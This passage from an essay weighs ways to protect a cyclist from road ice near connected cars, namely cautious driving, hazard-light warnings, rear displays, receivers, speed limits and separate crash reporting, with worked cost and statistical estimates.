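Cautious driving has the best results in the table, but it protects people only from the agent itself. With the cyclist 5 metres behind, a connected car that slows at 1 metre per second squared takes 18 metres to stop, which leaves the cyclist enough room. The ice is 200 metres ahead of the car, so slowing this gently delays its passengers by a few seconds. The cyclist is now safe from the car but is still riding towards the ice. Caution has a greater downside on a busy road, where it reduces the number of vehicles that get through.

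Chan and colleagues point out that some infrastructure, such as a shared communication protocol, is useful only once others adopt it, while a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps immediately. Cautious driving also helps immediately, because the first car to do it protects everyone around it. A regulator could therefore require it before any of the other designs is ready.

To protect the cyclist from the ice itself, the car could pass on the warning by switching on its hazard lights. It should do so at once, because at its present speed it will be 110 metres ahead of the cyclist by the time it reaches the bend. The car already has the lights, so the cost is mostly software. But hazard lights don't explain what is wrong. If the cyclist assumes the car is about to park, they might pull out to overtake it and end up on the ice anyway. A rear display showing the road sign for a skidding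 car would be clearer.

The extra clarity costs money. Suppose the software for 100,000 cars costs €500,000 and prevents 500 falls over the cars' lifetime, or €1,000 per fall prevented. Adding a display to each car for €40 costs €4 million. If the displays prevent 200 more falls, they cost €20,000 per fall prevented. Averaging the two measures gives about €6,400, which makes the display look like a better bargain than it is. An operator could reasonably be required to install the software and still dispute the display.

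The car should show a human-readable warning only when someone behind it is heading for the danger and could still avoid it. If its hazard lights flashed for every distant patch of ice, people would soon ignore them.

Receivers can still warn a cyclist who comes along an hour after the car has gone. At €40 each, receivers for 100,000 cyclists would cost €4 million, plus replacements for lost and broken ones. If 60% of cyclists ride with the receiver switched on, and a connected car has already reported the ice in a fifth of cases, a cyclist approaching ice would get a warning only 12% of the time. A subsidy that covers half the price would reach fewer people, and would mostly miss those who can't afford the other half. Children and visitors are easy to overlook in any such scheme.

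A temporary speed limit on the icy stretch could slow everyone down. Lowering the limit from 50 to 30 km/h over one kilometre adds 48 seconds to a car's journey, or about 27 hours in total if 2,000 cars pass during the morning. Older cars become less likely to skid into somebody, even though they have no radio. But the cyclist was riding at about 22 km/h and has no reason to slow down. A sign that gives only the lower limit protects the cyclist from cars but not from a fall, so it also needs to mention the ice.

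This design is also the most likely to become levelling down. The design is justified if slower traffic protects people or gives them time to react. If connected cars could cross the ice at 50 km/h without endangering anyone, slowing them down only to remove their advantage would help nobody.

Under separate reporting, the operator would publish crash figures for people on the channel and people off it, so that a fall in the average couldn't hide a rise among outsiders. This would not help the cyclist that morning. The main difficulties are collecting the data and agreeing on who counts as an outsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one without first checking that nobody is below. Both are wrong, though in different ways. An operator that never counts the injuries around its vehicles is closer to the second thrower,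 and reporting would at least require it to count them.

It might look and still find nothing. A cyclist who falls on ice without touching a car may never appear in the operator's records or the police's. Small changes are also hard to distinguish from chance. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of disease can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10% or more. Crash counts have a similar limit. A count of 400 typically varies by about 20 from chance alone, so a change of 40, or 10%, would begin to stand out. Detecting the 3% rise from the model of chance meetings would take about 4,400 crashes. A city that recorded 400 cyclist crashes a year would need 11 years to record that many, and by then the cars, the roads and the number of cyclists would all have changed. Cities would have to pool their figures to get an answer sooner.
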